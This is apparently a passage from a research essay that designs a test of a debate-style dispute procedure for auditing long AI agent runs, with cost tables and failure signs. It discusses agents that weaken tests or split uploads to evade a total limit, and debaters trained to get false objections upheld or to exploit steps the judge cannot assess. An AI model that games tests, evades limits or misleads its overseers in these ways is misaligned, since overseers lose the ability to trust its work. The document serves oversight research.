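A test of the dispute procedure could extend Mohammadi's design to much longer runs. Planted faults are better than faults people find afterwards, because people disagree about where runs go wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG*, trained annotators marked errors in 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps, and their agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

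The researchers would restore a successful run at a chosen step, change one action and let the agent continue from there. They would score runs in which the agent repairs the fault separately. The editing can leave clues, as it did in Who&When Pro, so they should make a harmless change in the same way at the same step of the matching clean run. The test needs four kinds of run:

| Run | Correct verdict | What it measures |
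|---|---|---|
| Clean, with a harmless change | No fault | How often the procedure convicts a blameless supplier |
| One planted fault, such as a weakened test | A fault at the known step | Whether the judge finds the fault and where |
| A fault spread over many steps, such as 400 small uploads | A broken limit on the total | Whether the procedure blames an innocent step instead |
| Clean, with a strange but permitted action | No fault | Whether a challenger can exploit confusion |

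Both clean and faulty runs should include honest and misleading parties. On the clean runs, one challenger would tell the truth and another would be trained to get false objections upheld. On the faulty runs, some of the supplier's debaters would be trained to get the fault excused. Only telling a model to mislead is too mild a test. Kenton and colleagues found that a solver instructed to give wrong answers soon learned to solve the problems correctly, because that earned more reward.

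The same judge, or judges of equal ability, would use five methods on these runs:

- reading everything;
- checking random steps;
- accepting the verdict of one AI reviewer;
- hearing a challenger who names the step;
- halving the run and judging the last step.

The reviewer could be modeled on the AI judge in *ScopeBench* (2026), which can search a whole run and open any step. To make an accusation, the judge must give the number of the call, the rule the call broke and a short reason. A challenger who names the step could use the same format, and the referee would then decide.

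Every method should use the same display of the run, because the display affects the result. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered 93 percent of questions about agent runs correctly with a new interface and 80 percent with another. The score for each method should combine the share of faulty runs it rejects, the share of clean runs it rejects and the time it takes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores answers about the fault's location by counting both exact matches and those within a fixed number of steps. After the verdict, the researchers could also ask the judge about matters not in dispute, to see whether the winning side gave the judge a false impression of those matters.

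To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 90 percent accuracy, the test needs about 200 verdicts for each method. Reading 200 runs of 4,096 steps in full would take people about 27,000 hours. The researchers could instead give human judges runs of 200 steps, which take under seven hours each to read, and give the longest runs to a weak model. They would also need many clean runs. If a method makes no false accusations in 100 clean runs, its true false-accusation rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. Mohammadi calculates that if one run in twenty is faulty, a reviewer with that rate could be wrong in nearly half its accusations.

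### What each method costs

An auditor who reads a random 1 percent of the billing run, or 41 steps, spends 82 minutes and has a 1 percent chance of catching a single bad step. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor has to read 3,892 steps, which saves less than seven hours out of 137. Random checks work much better if the agent misbehaves often. If it had weakened ten tests at different steps, about 1,060 checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and if it had weakened 400, about 30 checks would be enough.

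Twelve halvings plus one judgement appear to take much less work. In a dispute about what a file contained, the referee compares 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, and then spends perhaps six minutes reading the 1,500 words it needs to judge the edit. In a dispute about conduct, however, the supplier denies any fault at every midpoint, so the challenger's answers alone decide which half the referee keeps. After twelve rounds, the referee reaches the step that the challenger could have named in its first message.

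The referee might distrust those answers and read the first half of the remaining stretch in each round. It would then read

2,048 + 1,024 + … + 1 = 4,095 steps,

one fewer than the whole run.

| Method | What the referee reads | Referee's time | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | 4,096 steps | 137 hours | The reader recognises the fault |
| Random checks of 1 percent | 41 steps | 82 minutes | The sample includes the fault, a 1 percent chance |
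| Random checks of 95 percent | 3,892 steps | 130 hours | The sample includes the fault, a 95 percent chance |
| One AI reviewer | Nothing | None | The reviewer finds the fault and accuses nobody falsely |
| A challenger names the step | 1,500 words | 6 minutes | The challenger finds the fault and the referee judges it correctly |
| Halving by the parties' answers | 24 short answers and 1,500 words | Just over 6 minutes | The same as when a challenger names the step |
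| Halving by the referee's own reading | 4,095 steps and 1,500 words | 137 hours | All twelve decisions and the final judgement |

The six minutes don't include the challenger's work. A human challenger would have to search two million words, which would take the same 137 hours that the referee saved. If a model does the search instead, it reads about 2.7 million tokens, which would cost about $14 at $5 per million. The supplier's model also has to read the trace to answer, which doubles the cost. This is still far less than paying a person to do the search, but most of the saving comes from having a model read the trace, which a single AI reviewer also does.

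The referee contributes by rejecting false accusations. Suppose five runs in a hundred are faulty, and a reviewer objects to 80 percent of the faulty runs and 20 percent of the clean ones, raising four valid objections and 19 false ones. If a referee judges each objection correctly 90 percent of the time, about 3.6 valid objections and 1.9 false ones survive. Judging them takes 138 minutes of the referee's time and saves the company from accusing about 17 blameless suppliers, but the referee occasionally dismisses a fault that the reviewer had found. A real test would measure these rates instead of assuming them.

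### Signs that the procedure is failing

An average score can hide the fact that a procedure rewards the wrong skill. One sign of this is that verdicts depend on who speaks last. Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. Brown and colleagues found that a false note placed after the run moved verdicts about twice as much as the same note in the middle. Researchers can test for this effect by rerunning each dispute with the order reversed. Some verdicts would change on a repeat anyway, so they should also rerun disputes in the original order and compare how often verdicts change in each case.

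Another symptom is that the challenger's objections cluster on confusing steps. The researchers can have several fresh judges rate each step without hearing any argument, and treat a step as confusing if the judges disagree about it. If the planted faults are spread evenly but the objections fall mostly on the confusing steps, the challenger has probably learned which steps the judge can't assess. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained sometimes did this by complaining about ambiguous wording in the problem. These objections earned some reward, although they rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

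Losses by honest challengers are the most serious symptom, because the procedure relies on these challengers. To find out why they lose, the researchers can tell a challenger exactly where the planted fault is and have it report the fault truthfully. If this challenger wins and an ordinary one loses, the ordinary one needs help finding the fault. If both lose, a better search won't help, because the judge can't recognise a valid objection. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they used the right answers to train critics. The critics learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but were slow to learn to convince the judge.
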